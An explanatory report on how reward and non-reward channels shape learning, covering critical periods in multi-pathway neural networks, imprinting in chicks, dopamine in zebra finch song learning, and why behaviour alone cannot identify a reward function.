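Gating one of two pathways can have a larger effect than gating both. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that covering one eye of a young kitten caused permanent loss of vision in that eye. Covering both eyes for the same period had less effect, which suggests that the eyes compete.

Kleinman and colleagues reproduced the competition in a network with two pathways, A and B. Both receive the same input x, and the output y is the sum of what they produce:

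y = (Ω_A + Ω_B) x

Each Ω is the product of a pathway's D matrices of weights, one per layer. The task breaks down into separate features, and each feature has a strength S that the network has to learn. Pathway A contributes K_A to this and pathway B contributes K_B, so learning ends when K_A + K_B = S. Let p be the strength of a pathway's last layer for the feature, and q the strength of each earlier layer. The pathway's contribution is then K = p qᴰ⁻¹, and its layers change over time as follows:

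τ dq/dt = qᴰ⁻² p (S − K_A − K_B)

τ dp/dt = qᴰ⁻¹ (S − K_A − K_B)

Here τ sets the speed of learning. Each pathway has its own p and q, but both pathways share the error in brackets. The factors in front of this error are larger in a pathway that has already learned more, so that pathway learns faster.

To imitate a covered eye, Kleinman and colleagues temporarily froze pathway B's weights but still counted its output towards the total. When they froze B for the first 15 of 1,000 epochs, pathway A learned most of the feature, and this imbalance grew as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 13. A 15-epoch freeze that began at epoch 100 made almost no difference.

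The same thing happened in a larger simulation with several features and four layers per pathway. After a block during the first 150 epochs, A learned every feature. A block of the same length from epoch 400 affected only the weaker features, which the network had not yet learned, and one from epoch 750 affected none. The researchers also imitated an experiment Guillery reported in 1972, in which a small part of the open eye's retina was damaged. They blocked B early and permanently removed one feature from A. B then learned only that feature.

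In an example worked out from the equations, S is 10, and both pathways start with p at 0 and q at 1. An early block of B lasts until A has learned 0.59. A late block begins once each pathway has learned 4.9.

| Layers in each pathway | A after early block | B after early block | A after late block | B after late block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
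| 3 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 5.1 | 4.9 |

With one layer, A keeps its small lead of 0.59. With more layers, A learns faster than B until the task is learned, so its lead grows. The total is 10 in every row, so the block changes how the pathways divide the task but not the network's final output for a given input.

### Why no reward can copy the block

Suppose the two pathways start with equal weights, and the reward function sees only their summed output. Every reward then produces one error, which reaches both pathways. Since their weights and inputs are the same, they change by the same amount at each update and stay equal for life. No such reward can therefore give A the lead it gains when B is blocked. We deduced this from the equations, and it is not a published result.

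It holds for Markov rewards and for rewards that depend on age or history. It even holds for a reward function that takes the weights as input, as long as both pathways receive the same error. The two cues that always appeared together had the same problem because they also shared one error.

With both eyes open, the blocked animal and an unblocked one end up behaving the same. For a single feature, a reward that shrank the errors could also make the unblocked animal learn as slowly as the blocked one. But the two animals behave differently when the environment changes. If something covers eye A, an animal with three layers and an early block responds to the feature with a strength of 1.2, while the unblocked animal responds with a strength of 5.

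The argument assumes that nothing else distinguishes the pathways. Suppose each pathway's activity varied at random, and the learning rule strengthened whatever variation came before a reward. A reward function that took this activity as input could then favour pathway A by giving a reward only when A's activity was high.

### Pathways that start unequal

Real pathways never start exactly equal. *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022) shows how small differences in starting weights grow. In very deep pathways, the difference between 1/K_B and 1/K_A stays nearly constant during learning. If K_A starts at 0.11 and K_B at 0.10, they end up at 9.0 and 1.0 when their total is 10. Unequal starting weights can therefore produce the same division of labour as a block, but they are another non-reward channel.

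*Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives a general form of this rule for pathways with more than two layers. Suppose all D layers of a pathway have the same strength a, so that K = aᴰ. When learning proceeds in very small steps, any error changes a²⁻ᴰ by the same amount in both pathways, so the difference between their values of a²⁻ᴰ stays constant. A reward can therefore only move the animal back and forth along one curve on a graph of K_A against K_B. Under any reward, the pathway that starts ahead stays ahead, but blocking it for long enough would let the other one overtake it.

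This rule can fail when the learning rate is high. Kim and Lee showed that a high enough rate makes the network repeatedly overshoot its target, which makes unequal pathways more equal. With three layers and a strength of 10, this requires a learning rate above about 0.031. A reward that magnifies errors has the same effect as a higher learning rate, so it could also make the pathways more equal.

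By our own calculation, a reward could also reverse which pathway ends up stronger. In an example with two three-layer pathways, each layer has a strength of 1 in A and 0.8 in B. If the learner trains in small steps towards a total output of 10, A ends up contributing 7.7 and B 2.3. If the learner first receives one severe punishment, an outcome of −5.5 when it predicts 1.5, then with a learning rate of 0.1 A's layers fall to 0.30 and B's to 0.35, because the stronger pathway changes more. After the same training in small steps, B then ends up contributing 8.9 and A 1.1.

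This trick nearly erases what both pathways have learned, and the reward function needs their weights as input to compute the right punishment. It also fails if the pathways start equal. Kim and Lee's update rule is the same for every pathway, so equal pathways stay equal whatever the step size.

### Experiences that reach only one pathway

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, studied networks in which each pathway has its own input, much as an animal's two eyes can see different things. In a linear network with one layer and uncorrelated inputs, removing one input doesn't affect what the network learns from the others. With two layers, removing an input can delay learning of other features, but the network eventually finds the best solution.

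Deep nonlinear networks did not recover from a long enough period of early blur. The researchers gave each half of a picture to a separate pathway and blurred one half during early training. Even after another 180 epochs with both halves sharp, the networks responded almost entirely to the half that had always been sharp. Networks that also had to reconstruct one input from the other were much less affected. This extra task changes the learner by adding errors beyond the one from the main task.

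A reward function can treat the pathways differently when they have separate inputs. In a linear network without constant terms, a pathway that receives no input has no activity, so its weights don't change. A learner-reading reward could therefore imitate a block of B, again by our own deduction. It would cancel the error whenever B receives input, so that neither pathway learns, and leave the error unchanged when only A receives input, so that A learns.

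The imitation is slower than a real block because a real block would also let A learn from experiences that reach both eyes. If one experience in ten reaches A alone, A gets experiences it can learn from about a tenth as often under the imitation, and if every experience reaches both eyes, it learns nothing.

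## What happens when a timed window sets the reward itself?

Timing can change how an animal learns from a given reward, but an early window can also determine what the reward is. A duckling that spends its first day near a moving object will later work to see that object. A young zebra finch that hears an adult sing will practise for weeks until it can produce the same song. These goals depend on which object or which adult happened to be nearby, so genes can't specify them in full.

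### How a chick's preference narrows

In *filial imprinting*, a young animal's social behaviour narrows to a particular object or kind of object, normally its mother. *Mechanisms of avian imprinting* (Bolhuis, 1991) describes the usual experiment. Researchers hatch chicks in the dark, show them a conspicuous object for an hour or two when they are about a day old, and later let them choose between that object and a new one. At first a chick approaches almost anything conspicuous. With experience it stays near the familiar object, calls shrilly when the object disappears, and avoids new ones.

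McCabe (2026) reports in *Filial Imprinting* that chicks shown a rotating, lit red box or blue cylinder for 15 minutes still preferred it two days later. An hour's exposure didn't strengthen the preference, but made it harder to weaken by showing the chicks the other object the next day.

Even without training, chicks slightly prefer a red light to a yellow one, and chicks trained with the red light become more attached to it than chicks trained with the yellow light do to theirs. Another preference emerges later. At about 50 hours old, chicks that have never seen a hen prefer a stuffed jungle fowl to a red box, provided that they had some stimulation between about 20 and 40 hours after hatching. Time in a running wheel in complete darkness is enough stimulation. The head and neck seem to attract them, and a stuffed polecat attracts them as much as the fowl does.

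The window for imprinting can be longer, and its effects more reversible, than researchers once thought. Eckhard Hess reported in 1959 that ducklings' responses to a conspicuous object peaked about 15 hours after hatching and had almost disappeared by 30 hours. But in 1970 other researchers got chicks to start following an object as late as ten days after hatching. Salzen and Meyer kept chicks with a ball of one colour for three days, then with a ball of another colour for three more, and the chicks came to prefer the second ball. The first preference returned in some later experiments, so it is not entirely lost.

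Bolhuis suggests that the window may close because imprinting has succeeded. In an example of our own, a chick's attachment to an object starts at 0 and covers a tenth of the remaining distance to 1 with every hour the chick spends beside it. After ten hours with a red ball, the attachment is 0.65. A blue ball then appears, and the chick divides its time by the same exponential rule as the lever-pressing rats, with each attachment multiplied by 5. It spends 96 per cent of the next hour with the red ball and about two minutes with the blue one. The chick can still form attachments as readily as before, but it rarely gets the experience it needs to form another. If someone takes the red ball away, it will become attached to the blue one.

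Real chicks and ducklings do imprint on new objects if experimenters force them to stay nearby, and rearing ducklings in diffuse, patternless light keeps the window open longer. McCabe reports that imprinting depends on thyroid hormones, and that drugs acting on receptors for the inhibitory transmitter GABA can extend the window if researchers inject them into the relevant part of the brain on the fourth day. Extra thyroid hormone can't extend the window beyond about ten days.

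### Working to see the object

By 1966, Howard Hoffman and colleagues had trained newly hatched ducklings to peck a key for the sight of the object they had imprinted on, according to an abstract from that year reprinted by the Behaviorist Book Club. In the late 1960s, Patrick Bateson and Ellen Reese showed that chicks would work to bring a conspicuous object into view. In *Reinforcement by an imprinting stimulus versus water on simple schedules in ducklings*, DePaulo and Hoffman (1981) trained ducklings aged 5 to 28 days to peck a pole for brief views of an object they had imprinted on. Some schedules required a set number of pecks, and others rewarded the first peck after a set time, as in experiments with food or water.

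An object can reinforce an action without being an innate reward if the animal has learned that the object predicts one. Hoffman proposed that movement is the innate reward in imprinting, and that an object's colour and shape gain value by being paired with movement. Ducklings that had never seen an object move gave distress calls when it stood still in front of them, but not when it was moving. After they had spent time with the moving object, it calmed them even when it stood still.

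Exposure to an object is more likely to change what the chick finds rewarding than to produce ordinary value learning. If a Markov reward for seeing movement were enough to explain imprinting, the object should lose its value after staying still for long enough, but Bolhuis reports that the data do not confirm this prediction. Chicks also imprint on objects that never move. A Markov reward for seeing anything conspicuous would explain those cases, but not why a chick avoids new objects that are just as conspicuous.

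### A song memorised and then practised

Male zebra finches learn a song in two overlapping phases, memorising and practising, and nobody gives them food for singing well. *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement* (Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual timetable. A young male normally memorises an adult tutor's song by 35 days of age. He starts to babble at about 30 days, sings recognisable but variable syllables from about 40 days, and settles on a stable song at about 90 days.

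The memory also affects what young birds like to hear. *Why and how the early-life environment affects development of coping behaviours* cites an experiment in which young males preferred the song they had heard during the sensitive period to both their own song and a new one.

Young finches readily copy an adult they live with but not a song played through a loudspeaker. Tanaka, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *A mesocortical dopamine circuit enables the cultural transmission of vocal behaviour*, found a likely reason in the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain area that sends dopamine to HVC, a song area of the forebrain. They recorded 22 neurons in the periaqueductal gray of young males that had never had a tutor, and 18 fired more when an adult sang nearby. On average, these neurons did not respond to a recorded song, a silent adult male or a female. Their firing was not locked to particular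 syllables and could continue for hundreds of milliseconds after the song ended, so it seems to signal that a suitable tutor is singing rather than what he sings.

### Dopamine and the bird's own mistakes

In mammals, many dopamine neurons signal prediction errors about rewards such as juice. In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues tested whether dopamine neurons also signal errors in a bird's singing. They recorded 125 midbrain neurons in 26 zebra finches. A little under half the times a bird sang a chosen syllable, a loudspeaker played a 50-millisecond sound over it, so the syllable sounded to the bird like a mistake.

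Seventeen neurons responded to the distortion, including 13 of the 14 that the team had confirmed were connected to *Area X*, the part of the basal ganglia used for singing. The seventeen neurons' firing fell by an average of 75 per cent after a distorted syllable and rose by an average of 77 per cent when the distortion did not occur. The rise was larger when the bird had more reason to expect distortion. When the team distorted one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time, firing rose by 67 per cent when the first was left undistorted and by 22 per cent when the second was.

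The same neurons did not respond to the distortion when the bird was silent and heard it in a recording of its song, so the sound was not unpleasant in itself. Gadagkar and colleagues compare the bird to a pianist, for whom A-sharp is a wrong note only if the music calls for a different one.

Those birds were adults hearing artificial mistakes, but in 2025 two teams published measurements from juveniles learning naturally. Kasdin and colleagues left six males with their parents until they were about 47 days old, then isolated them and recorded their songs and the dopamine in Area X from day 61 to day 100. For 25 syllables, they took 124 acoustic measurements of each rendition and calculated its distance from the bird's own adult version. A rendition counted as good if it was closer to the adult version than the previous 11 renditions were on average.

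Dopamine rose after the best tenth of renditions for 24 of the 25 syllables and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. Within groups of 150 renditions, one direction of change in the sound went with the most dopamine, and the song tended to move that way over the next few hundred renditions.

The signal was a prediction error rather than a plain score, because good recent performances lowered the response to the current one. Suppose a rendition scores 0.65 for how well it matches the goal. If recent renditions averaged 0.60, the error is +0.05. A few weeks later, when they average 0.80, the same sound gives an error of −0.15. The reward is history-dependent because the goal came from a tutor. The change in error would not be enough by itself, since an ordinary learner's expectations also change with experience.

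The measure of quality has a weakness on that point because it compares each rendition with the song the bird ended up singing, not with the tutor's. If dopamine had pushed the song in some arbitrary direction, renditions close to the final song would still have come with more dopamine. Kasdin and colleagues partly address this by showing that while a bird was adding an element of its tutor's syllable to its own, renditions containing that element came with more dopamine than renditions without it.

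They also say that their recordings can't prove that dopamine causes the learning. *Dopamine Dynamics Drive Birdsong Learning* (Qi, 2024) provides better evidence. Qi blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the same region for a day and used a neural network to estimate how mature each syllable sounded. The 15 syllables, from seven juveniles, matured much less that day than the day before, although the birds did not sing significantly less. *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning* (Qi, Schreiner and colleagues, 2025) found that learning also requires another transmitter, acetylcholine, but that only dopamine tracks how good each rendition is.

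### One fixed rule for both cases

If a chick raised with a red box and a chick raised with a blue cylinder are shown both objects, each will approach the one it was raised with. A reward that depends only on what is in front of the animal cannot explain this difference, but one that also depends on the animal's history can. Every chick can have the same rule, "approach whatever you saw in the window". For the finch, the rule is "match the song you heard then".

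To see what such a rule contains, let x be a list of numbers describing what the animal sees or hears, and let m be a stored list of the same kind, the *template*. Our own simplified version has two lines:

reward = similarity of x to m

m ← m + g(age) b(x) (x − m)

The first line rewards the animal for a match. The second has the same form as Q-learning's update, with x − m as the error. The factor g(age) is the window, which is large while the animal can store a template and near zero afterwards, and b(x) is a bias about what it may store. In these two lines, only m differs from one animal to the next, and the animal's history determines it.

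The finch needs both factors because it hears itself as well as its tutor. If it kept updating the template with its own babbling, the template would soon match the babbling. The bird would then get nearly full reward for babbling and have no reason to improve. Closing the window before practice starts would prevent this, but memorising and babbling overlap by several days. The bird must therefore also distinguish its tutor's song from its own, and the midbrain neurons that respond only to a singing adult could help it do so.

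The short sentences also leave out some of what the animals do. Soon after a brief exposure, a chick temporarily prefers something slightly different from what it saw, which McCabe suggests helps it learn what its mother looks like from several angles. Chicks also prefer heads and necks, which makes a hen more attractive to them whatever they saw in the window. This preference affects what they approach but does not seem to restrict what they can learn, since chicks that had already developed it could still imprint on a red box.

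Tutoring doesn't determine every part of a finch's song. Makoto Araki and colleagues reported in 2016 that zebra finches fostered by Bengalese finches learned the foster species' syllables but sang them with the silent gaps of their own species. The rule would have to be closer to "match the syllables you heard from a live adult, with the gaps you were born to expect".

### A richer reward, or timing in disguise?

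We can understand such a rule as a reward function that includes more than a list of pleasant things. The value of water depends on how dehydrated an animal is, but we don't treat dehydration as a separate channel of influence. The reward can likewise depend on a template. The rule stays fixed throughout life, and the part of the animal that practises can be an ordinary trial-and-error learner. Dopamine in Area X behaves as this account predicts, and the signal remains important after the bird has learned its song. When Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, repeatedly inhibited dopamine signalling at the start of adult birds' songs, the songs gradually and severely deteriorated.

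The other interpretation is that the window and the storage rule determine the template, and the reward only compares behaviour with it. Dehydration can vary only between too little water and enough, whereas a template can take a vast number of forms. A reward also can't direct the learning that stores the template, because a single number can't specify what the tutor sang. On this account, the reward function contains a second learner with its own learning rate, gating and cue bias, so the non-reward channels still exist inside it.

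Replacing the tutor or the imprinting object doesn't decide between these accounts, because both predict that the animal will want the replacement. Shifting the window is a little more informative, because it shows whether timing can change while the rest of the rule stays the same. The GABA drugs and the diffuse light both extended the time in which young birds could imprint. Finches raised without a tutor can also still memorise a song later than usual. In one of Tanaka and colleagues' experiments, such birds did so at about 43 days old, after five daily 90-minute sessions with an adult.

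For chicks, however, some of the window's timing may not need to be specified. If the window closes partly because attached chicks avoid new objects, as in the example with the two balls, the reward itself produces that part of the timing. The limit of about ten days and the effects of the drugs suggest that avoidance is not the whole explanation. Avoidance also can't explain why the window closes for finches if they keep living with adults whose songs they could still hear and store.

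Interfering with dopamine is more informative, because experimenters can do it during memorising or during practice, and in different parts of the brain.

| Region | Interference | Effect on song learning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HVC | Receptors blocked during tutoring | No copying | Tanaka and colleagues |
| HVC | Receptors blocked just after tutoring | Normal copying | Tanaka and colleagues |
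| HVC | Dopamine fibres destroyed at 30 days | No copying | Tanaka and colleagues |
| HVC | Dopamine fibres destroyed at 45 days | Normal copying | Tanaka and colleagues |
| Area X | Receptors blocked during tutoring | Normal copying | Tanaka and colleagues |
| Area X | Receptors blocked during a day of practice | Slower improvement | Qi |

Dopamine therefore has different roles in HVC and Area X. In HVC, it helps the bird store a template of its tutor's song, and copying no longer depends on dopamine there once the bird has heard enough of its tutor. In Area X, the bird needs dopamine only while practising, not while memorising. Blocking dopamine in HVC during tutoring did not make young birds less attentive to their tutors, so they apparently saw and heard the tutor but did not store the song.

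The dopamine in HVC acts as a gate, allowing learning while a suitable adult is singing. It could be called a reward for listening to a tutor, but it does not score anything the young bird does. The team recorded HVC in four birds before and after a first lesson. None of them sang during the lesson or for several hours afterwards, yet their HVC neurons began to respond precisely to the tutor's song within about an hour.

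Experimenters can also make an animal store something it would otherwise ignore. Tanaka and colleagues used light to release dopamine in the HVC of young finches while a loudspeaker played a song. The finches later copied the recording to a significant degree, but not if a drug had blocked the dopamine receptors during playback. McCabe describes an experiment on chicks that used no imprinting object. Researchers instead stimulated the part of the forebrain that stores imprinting memories with electrical pulses, at either 1.5 or 4.5 per second, for a total of five hours. The chicks later approached a light that flashed at the rate they had received. In both experiments, changing what the animal stored was enough to change its goal.

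These results favour the view that timing and storage specify the goal, but they don't make the reward redundant. A finch with a template but no dopamine signal in Area X would know what to sing but would improve slowly, if at all. The rule also passes the length test that the simulating reward failed. Kasdin and colleagues analysed about four syllables per finch and summarised each rendition of a syllable with 23 numbers. If each number takes four bits, a genome that specified one such song would need 4 × 23 × 4 = 368 bits. Specifying the ages at which a window opens and closes takes about 20 bits, if each age is one of 1,024 possibilities, plus whatever the storage rule needs, and the tutor supplies the rest of the information. Those 20 bits still describe a window, whether we count them as part of the reward function or as part of the learner.

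## How could one tell which channel is at work?

The finch experiments could separate storing a song from practising it because researchers interfered with dopamine in two parts of the brain at different times. Someone who only watches an animal can't separate the two, because many combinations of reward and learner would produce the same behaviour.

### Many explanations for one behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* for an observer who knows what the animal would do in every state. Their term *planner*, which corresponds to the learner here, means anything that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward are *compatible* with a policy if the planner produces that policy from that reward.

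Behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, because for any policy there is a planner that produces that policy whatever reward function it is given.

Suppose a rat in a maze always turns towards the arm that contains food. At least five pairs fit.

| What the reward function favours | What the planner does |
|---|---|
| Eating | Plans well |
| Nothing, because every reward is zero | Always turns towards food |
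| Turning towards food, for its own sake | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Turning away from food, for its own sake | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Not eating | Plans well, but for the lowest total |

Watching the rat in more mazes doesn't help, because the policy already includes what the rat would do if the food moved, and every pair in the table reproduces that policy. More mazes do help an observer who can assume that the rat plans perfectly, but that assumption doesn't come from the rat's behaviour.

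The last two rows are the least troubling. They reverse the sign of both the reward and the planner, and this report's definition of a reward as something the learner acts to increase excludes them. The third row contains the reward that lists the right actions, which made the triviality objection possible.

### Why the simplest pair isn't the right one

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and show that preferring the simplest pair doesn't single out the right one.

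In any compatible pair, including the true one, applying the planner to the reward gives the policy. A description of the pair, plus a short instruction to combine its two parts, therefore also describes the policy. A few more short instructions turn the policy into the second, third or fourth row of the table, so the descriptions of those rows are never much longer than that of the true pair. The fifth row's description is about as long as the first's because the two rows differ only by two minus signs.

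Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is usually longer, at least for people. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of the planner has to include such details and separate them from what people want, whereas the policy only specifies what they would pay. All the length comparisons depend on the programming language, because an artificial language could give the true pair a very short name.

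An observer can detect a reward function that contains a copy of a learner by counting the bits needed to describe it, but the shortest pair of planner and reward function may still be the wrong one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs further assumptions about the reward or the planner. People routinely agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share some of these assumptions.

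The assumptions are partly value judgements when the goal is to help people get what they want, but when the question is whether a chick has a reward or a reflex, some of them are claims about the chick's brain that an experimenter can check.

### Expectations and costs

Bayesian decision theory has a similar ambiguity. It describes an animal that combines a *prior*, its expectation before it has any evidence, with a *cost* for each kind of mistake. After receiving evidence x, the animal chooses the response a with the lowest expected cost, which means the lowest value of

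Σ P(x | s) P(s) L(s, a)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world, P(s) is the prior and L(s, a) is the loss from response a in state s. Because the prior and the loss appear only as a product, doubling the prior for one state and halving every loss in that state leaves the choices unchanged. Rescaling the priors so that they add up to one doesn't change the choices either. The prior is an innate expectation in the learner and the loss is part of the reward, so this is another case in which a change in either channel can produce the same choices.

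Suppose a rabbit hears a rustle and can flee or stay. A realistic rabbit expects a fox behind one rustle in ten and treats staying when there is a fox as nine times as bad as fleeing from nothing. A pessimistic rabbit expects a fox behind one in two and treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Both flee whenever a fox is more likely to make that particular sound than something harmless is.

Experience can show which channel is at work. Suppose each rabbit holds its expectation as firmly as if it had already heard ten rustles, then hears a hundred harmless ones. The pessimistic rabbit's odds of a fox fall from 5:5 to 5:105, so it now flees only from sounds at least 21 times as likely to come from a fox. The realistic rabbit's odds fall from 1:9 to 1:109, but it still gives a missed fox nine times the weight, so its threshold is only about 12 times.

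Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, used matched pairs of this kind to test whether people represent priors and costs at all. They switched people from one pairing of prior and cost to another with the same best responses. Someone who had found those responses by trial and error would have no reason to change, but someone who combined separate models of the prior and the cost would have to relearn both, which should temporarily disturb the responses. The results supported separate models when people judged intervals of time, but not when they adapted to a *visuomotor rotation*, in which a cursor moves at an angle to the hand. So the answer for one task may not hold for another, even in the same species.

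### Tests that separate simple hypotheses

Behavioural experiments can distinguish between a few specific hypotheses, though they cannot exclude every pair that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows. Suppose chicks peck at red grains more than blue ones. Red might be rewarding in itself, or chicks might start life assigning a high value to pecking at red, learn faster about red, or peck at red by a fixed reflex. The table gives our own predictions for a Q-learning chick that keeps trying both colours.

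| Test | Red is rewarding | High starting value | Faster learning about red | Fixed reflex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First peck after hatching | No preference | Red | No preference | Red |
| Long experience, both colours equally nourishing | Red | No preference | No preference | Red |
| Pressing a plain key shows red, without food | Keeps pressing | Stops in the end | Doesn't press for red | Doesn't press for red |
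| Red grains become empty | Turns to blue, if food matters more than colour | Turns to blue | Turns to blue quickly | Keeps pecking at red |

The first two tests are enough to tell these four hypotheses apart. The others check for mixtures of them, since a chick could both find red rewarding and start with a high value for it.

*Changing what actions do*, as in the experiment with swapped controls, distinguishes a reward for an outcome from a tendency to perform a movement. But an animal that persists with the old movement may still be acting on a reward, because the movement itself might be rewarding.

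*Devaluing an outcome*, for example by making a food cause illness, needs similar care. An animal that plans ahead can stop working for the food as soon as it knows the food is bad, but a Q-learner can't, because its stored value for the action falls only gradually as it repeats the action. An animal that keeps working right after devaluation could therefore still be a reward learner, so the test has to continue until a stored value would have had time to fall.

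*Presenting cues separately* tests for a difference in associability. If a rat learns faster about tastes than lights, the taste should dominate after training with both cues together, but the difference should disappear after long training with each cue alone. If the taste is unpleasant in itself, rats should avoid it more under both kinds of training, and even when no punishment follows. A high starting strength for the taste would also give it an advantage when the cues appear together. Experimenters can rule this out by changing the punishment, as Garcia and Koelling did.

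Behavioural tests cannot separate some pairs of hypotheses. For example, a potential-based shaping reward produces the same behaviour as a matching change in starting values after any history, so only an intervention inside the animal can tell them apart. The shaped and preset learners described earlier both raised the value of a move from 0 to 4.5 because the next state had a potential of 10. If an experimenter blocks the reward input during that move, the shaped learner gets no bonus, so its error is zero and the move's value stays at 0. The preset learner doesn't use the bonus, so its error is still 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the move's value still rises to 4.5.

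The experimenter has to block the reward without blocking the prediction error, because blocking the error would stop both learners. (This comparison is also our own deduction.) This is hard to do by blocking dopamine, which often tracks errors. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in two parts of the rat striatum while the rats learned that one neutral cue predicted another. Dopamine tracked errors in these predictions too, although no reward was involved. So if blocking dopamine stops an animal from learning, the learning may still not have depended on a reward.

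### Acetylcholine and readiness to learn

If associability is a separate channel, the brain might have a separate signal for it. In *Accumbal acetylcholine signals associative salience during learning*, Zhang, Costa and colleagues (2025) looked for one in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum where dopamine tracks reward prediction errors. They used fluorescent sensors to record dopamine and another transmitter, acetylcholine, in 22 rats across several experiments. In the first experiment, one odour meant that a rat could get water from a nearby well, and another meant that going to the well would only lengthen the wait.

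Neither odour affected acetylcholine during the first ten trials. The signals then changed in a regular order.

| Change | Average trial |
|---|---|
| Acetylcholine begins to dip after both odours | 21 |
| Dopamine begins to differ between the odours | 54 |
| Acetylcholine dips begin to differ between the odours | 96 |
| Rat makes 18 correct choices in 20 trials | 248 |

The dips for the rewarded odour kept growing, while those for the other odour grew and then shrank. A model based on Mackintosh's theory, in which good predictors gain associability, predicted that both dips would keep growing. A model based on Pearce and Hall's theory, in which uncertainty raises associability, predicted that both would grow and then shrink, with no difference between the odours. A weighted sum of the two models fitted the data best.

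Switching which odour was rewarded gave clearer evidence that acetylcholine doesn't simply signal value. Five rats learned three pairs of odours and then learned each pair in reverse. By the time they had mastered the reversal, dopamine was higher for the newly rewarded odour. Acetylcholine dipped about equally for both, because the dip for the formerly rewarded odour had hardly changed. In another five rats that continued for ten sessions after the reversal, the dips eventually became larger for the newly rewarded odour.

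When acetylcholine dipped further, a given dopamine response also had a larger effect on the dopamine response to the odour in the next trial, as we would expect if acetylcholine set a learning rate. But Zhang and colleagues recorded acetylcholine without altering it, so this doesn't establish that the dips cause faster learning. They cite earlier work in which mice without a protein needed to release acetylcholine lacked normal dips and failed to tell a rewarded cue from an unrewarded one. Other researchers have concluded that acetylcholine elsewhere in the brain signals reward prediction errors.

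The rats had to learn which odours mattered, so the experiment didn't measure an innate difference in associability. Comparing the dips for a new taste and a new light could reveal one. But even a large difference couldn't by itself explain Garcia and Koelling's crossover. The dip comes when the cue appears, and on the first training trial a rat can't yet know whether illness or shock will follow. The signal could therefore provide a learning rate for each cue, but not the separate rate for each pair of cue and punishment that the crossover requires.

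### Dopamine that teaches without reward

A second teaching signal in the brain seems to strengthen actions whether or not they bring a reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to start each trial at a central port, listen to a burst of tones, and go left or right for water depending on whether the tones were mostly high or low. The researchers studied dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the part furthest back.

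Their hypothesis was that this dopamine carries an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action the animal takes and how strongly it expected to take it. If H is the strength of that expectation, from 0 to 1, a simple version of the rule is

H ← H + α(1 − H)

The rule has no reward term. If H starts at 0.5 and the learning rate α is 0.1, the first error is 0.5. After ten repetitions, H has risen to 0.83 and the error has fallen to 0.17.

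The recordings fitted this account. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when mice moved towards the side opposite the recording site, but did not change significantly when rewards were larger or smaller than expected. In nine mice, the response to the movement was smaller in the last training session than in the first. It grew when white noise replaced a familiar sound, because the mice could no longer predict their own movement from the sound. In the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, the response to the sound grew over training and shrank after the replacement, as a reward prediction error should.

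Greenstreet and colleagues also used light to release dopamine artificially.

| Where and when they released dopamine | Effect on choices |
|---|---|
| Tail, as the mouse chose a side after a sound | Growing bias towards that side |
| Tail, when the mouse learned the outcome | None |
| Tail, in a free choice | None |
| Ventral striatum, as the mouse chose a side after a sound | None |
| Ventral striatum, in a free choice | Bias towards the side with stimulation |

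Behaviour in the main task doesn't rule out a reward, because a history-dependent reward for repeating the previous response to a sound could make mice equally repetitive. But a learner acts to increase its reward, and mice didn't seek out or avoid a place where they received dopamine stimulation in the tail of the striatum. Since they did nothing to get more of this dopamine, it belongs to the learning rule.

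The signal still depends on reward indirectly. In a computer model, a learner with only action prediction errors never mastered the task because it kept repeating its initial random choices. A learner with only reward prediction errors mastered it, and a learner with both did so faster. Mice without the dopamine neurons that supply the tail learned more slowly and reached a lower level of performance. Briefly silencing the tail's output neurons hardly changed choices early in training, and the effect began to grow consistently only once mice chose correctly more than 65 per cent of the time.

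Reward therefore seems to establish the right responses, which the second system then stores as habits. Related habits in the tail of the primate caudate nucleus can last more than 100 days without reinforcement. So even if an animal with long experience keeps performing an action after its outcome has lost all value, a reward may have originally taught it the action.

Dopamine in the tail also responds to threats, including in the same mice. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals, but nobody has established how they work together. The experiment also did not identify an innate preference for a particular action. Evolution could plausibly adjust how strongly this system makes an animal repeat its actions, which would change the learner without changing the reward.

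### Byrnes's two systems

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives reward a much larger role in explaining what people and animals want. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argues that all human desires, including those for friendship and justice, come directly or indirectly from a reward function centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. These areas form most of what he calls the *steering subsystem*, which contains specific drives and reflexes that evolved. The cortex, striatum, cerebellum and some other areas form the *learning subsystem*, which he estimates makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain. It *learns from scratch*, meaning its outputs are useless at first and become useful only through experience.

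One of Byrnes's arguments uses MuZero, a program that learned to play board games and video games. If its reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never develop a goal such as fighting for justice. This is a good argument about a learner with random starting weights, but a chick with an innate tendency to peck at spots would do so even if every reward were zero. The argument therefore depends on the claim that the cortex learns from scratch.

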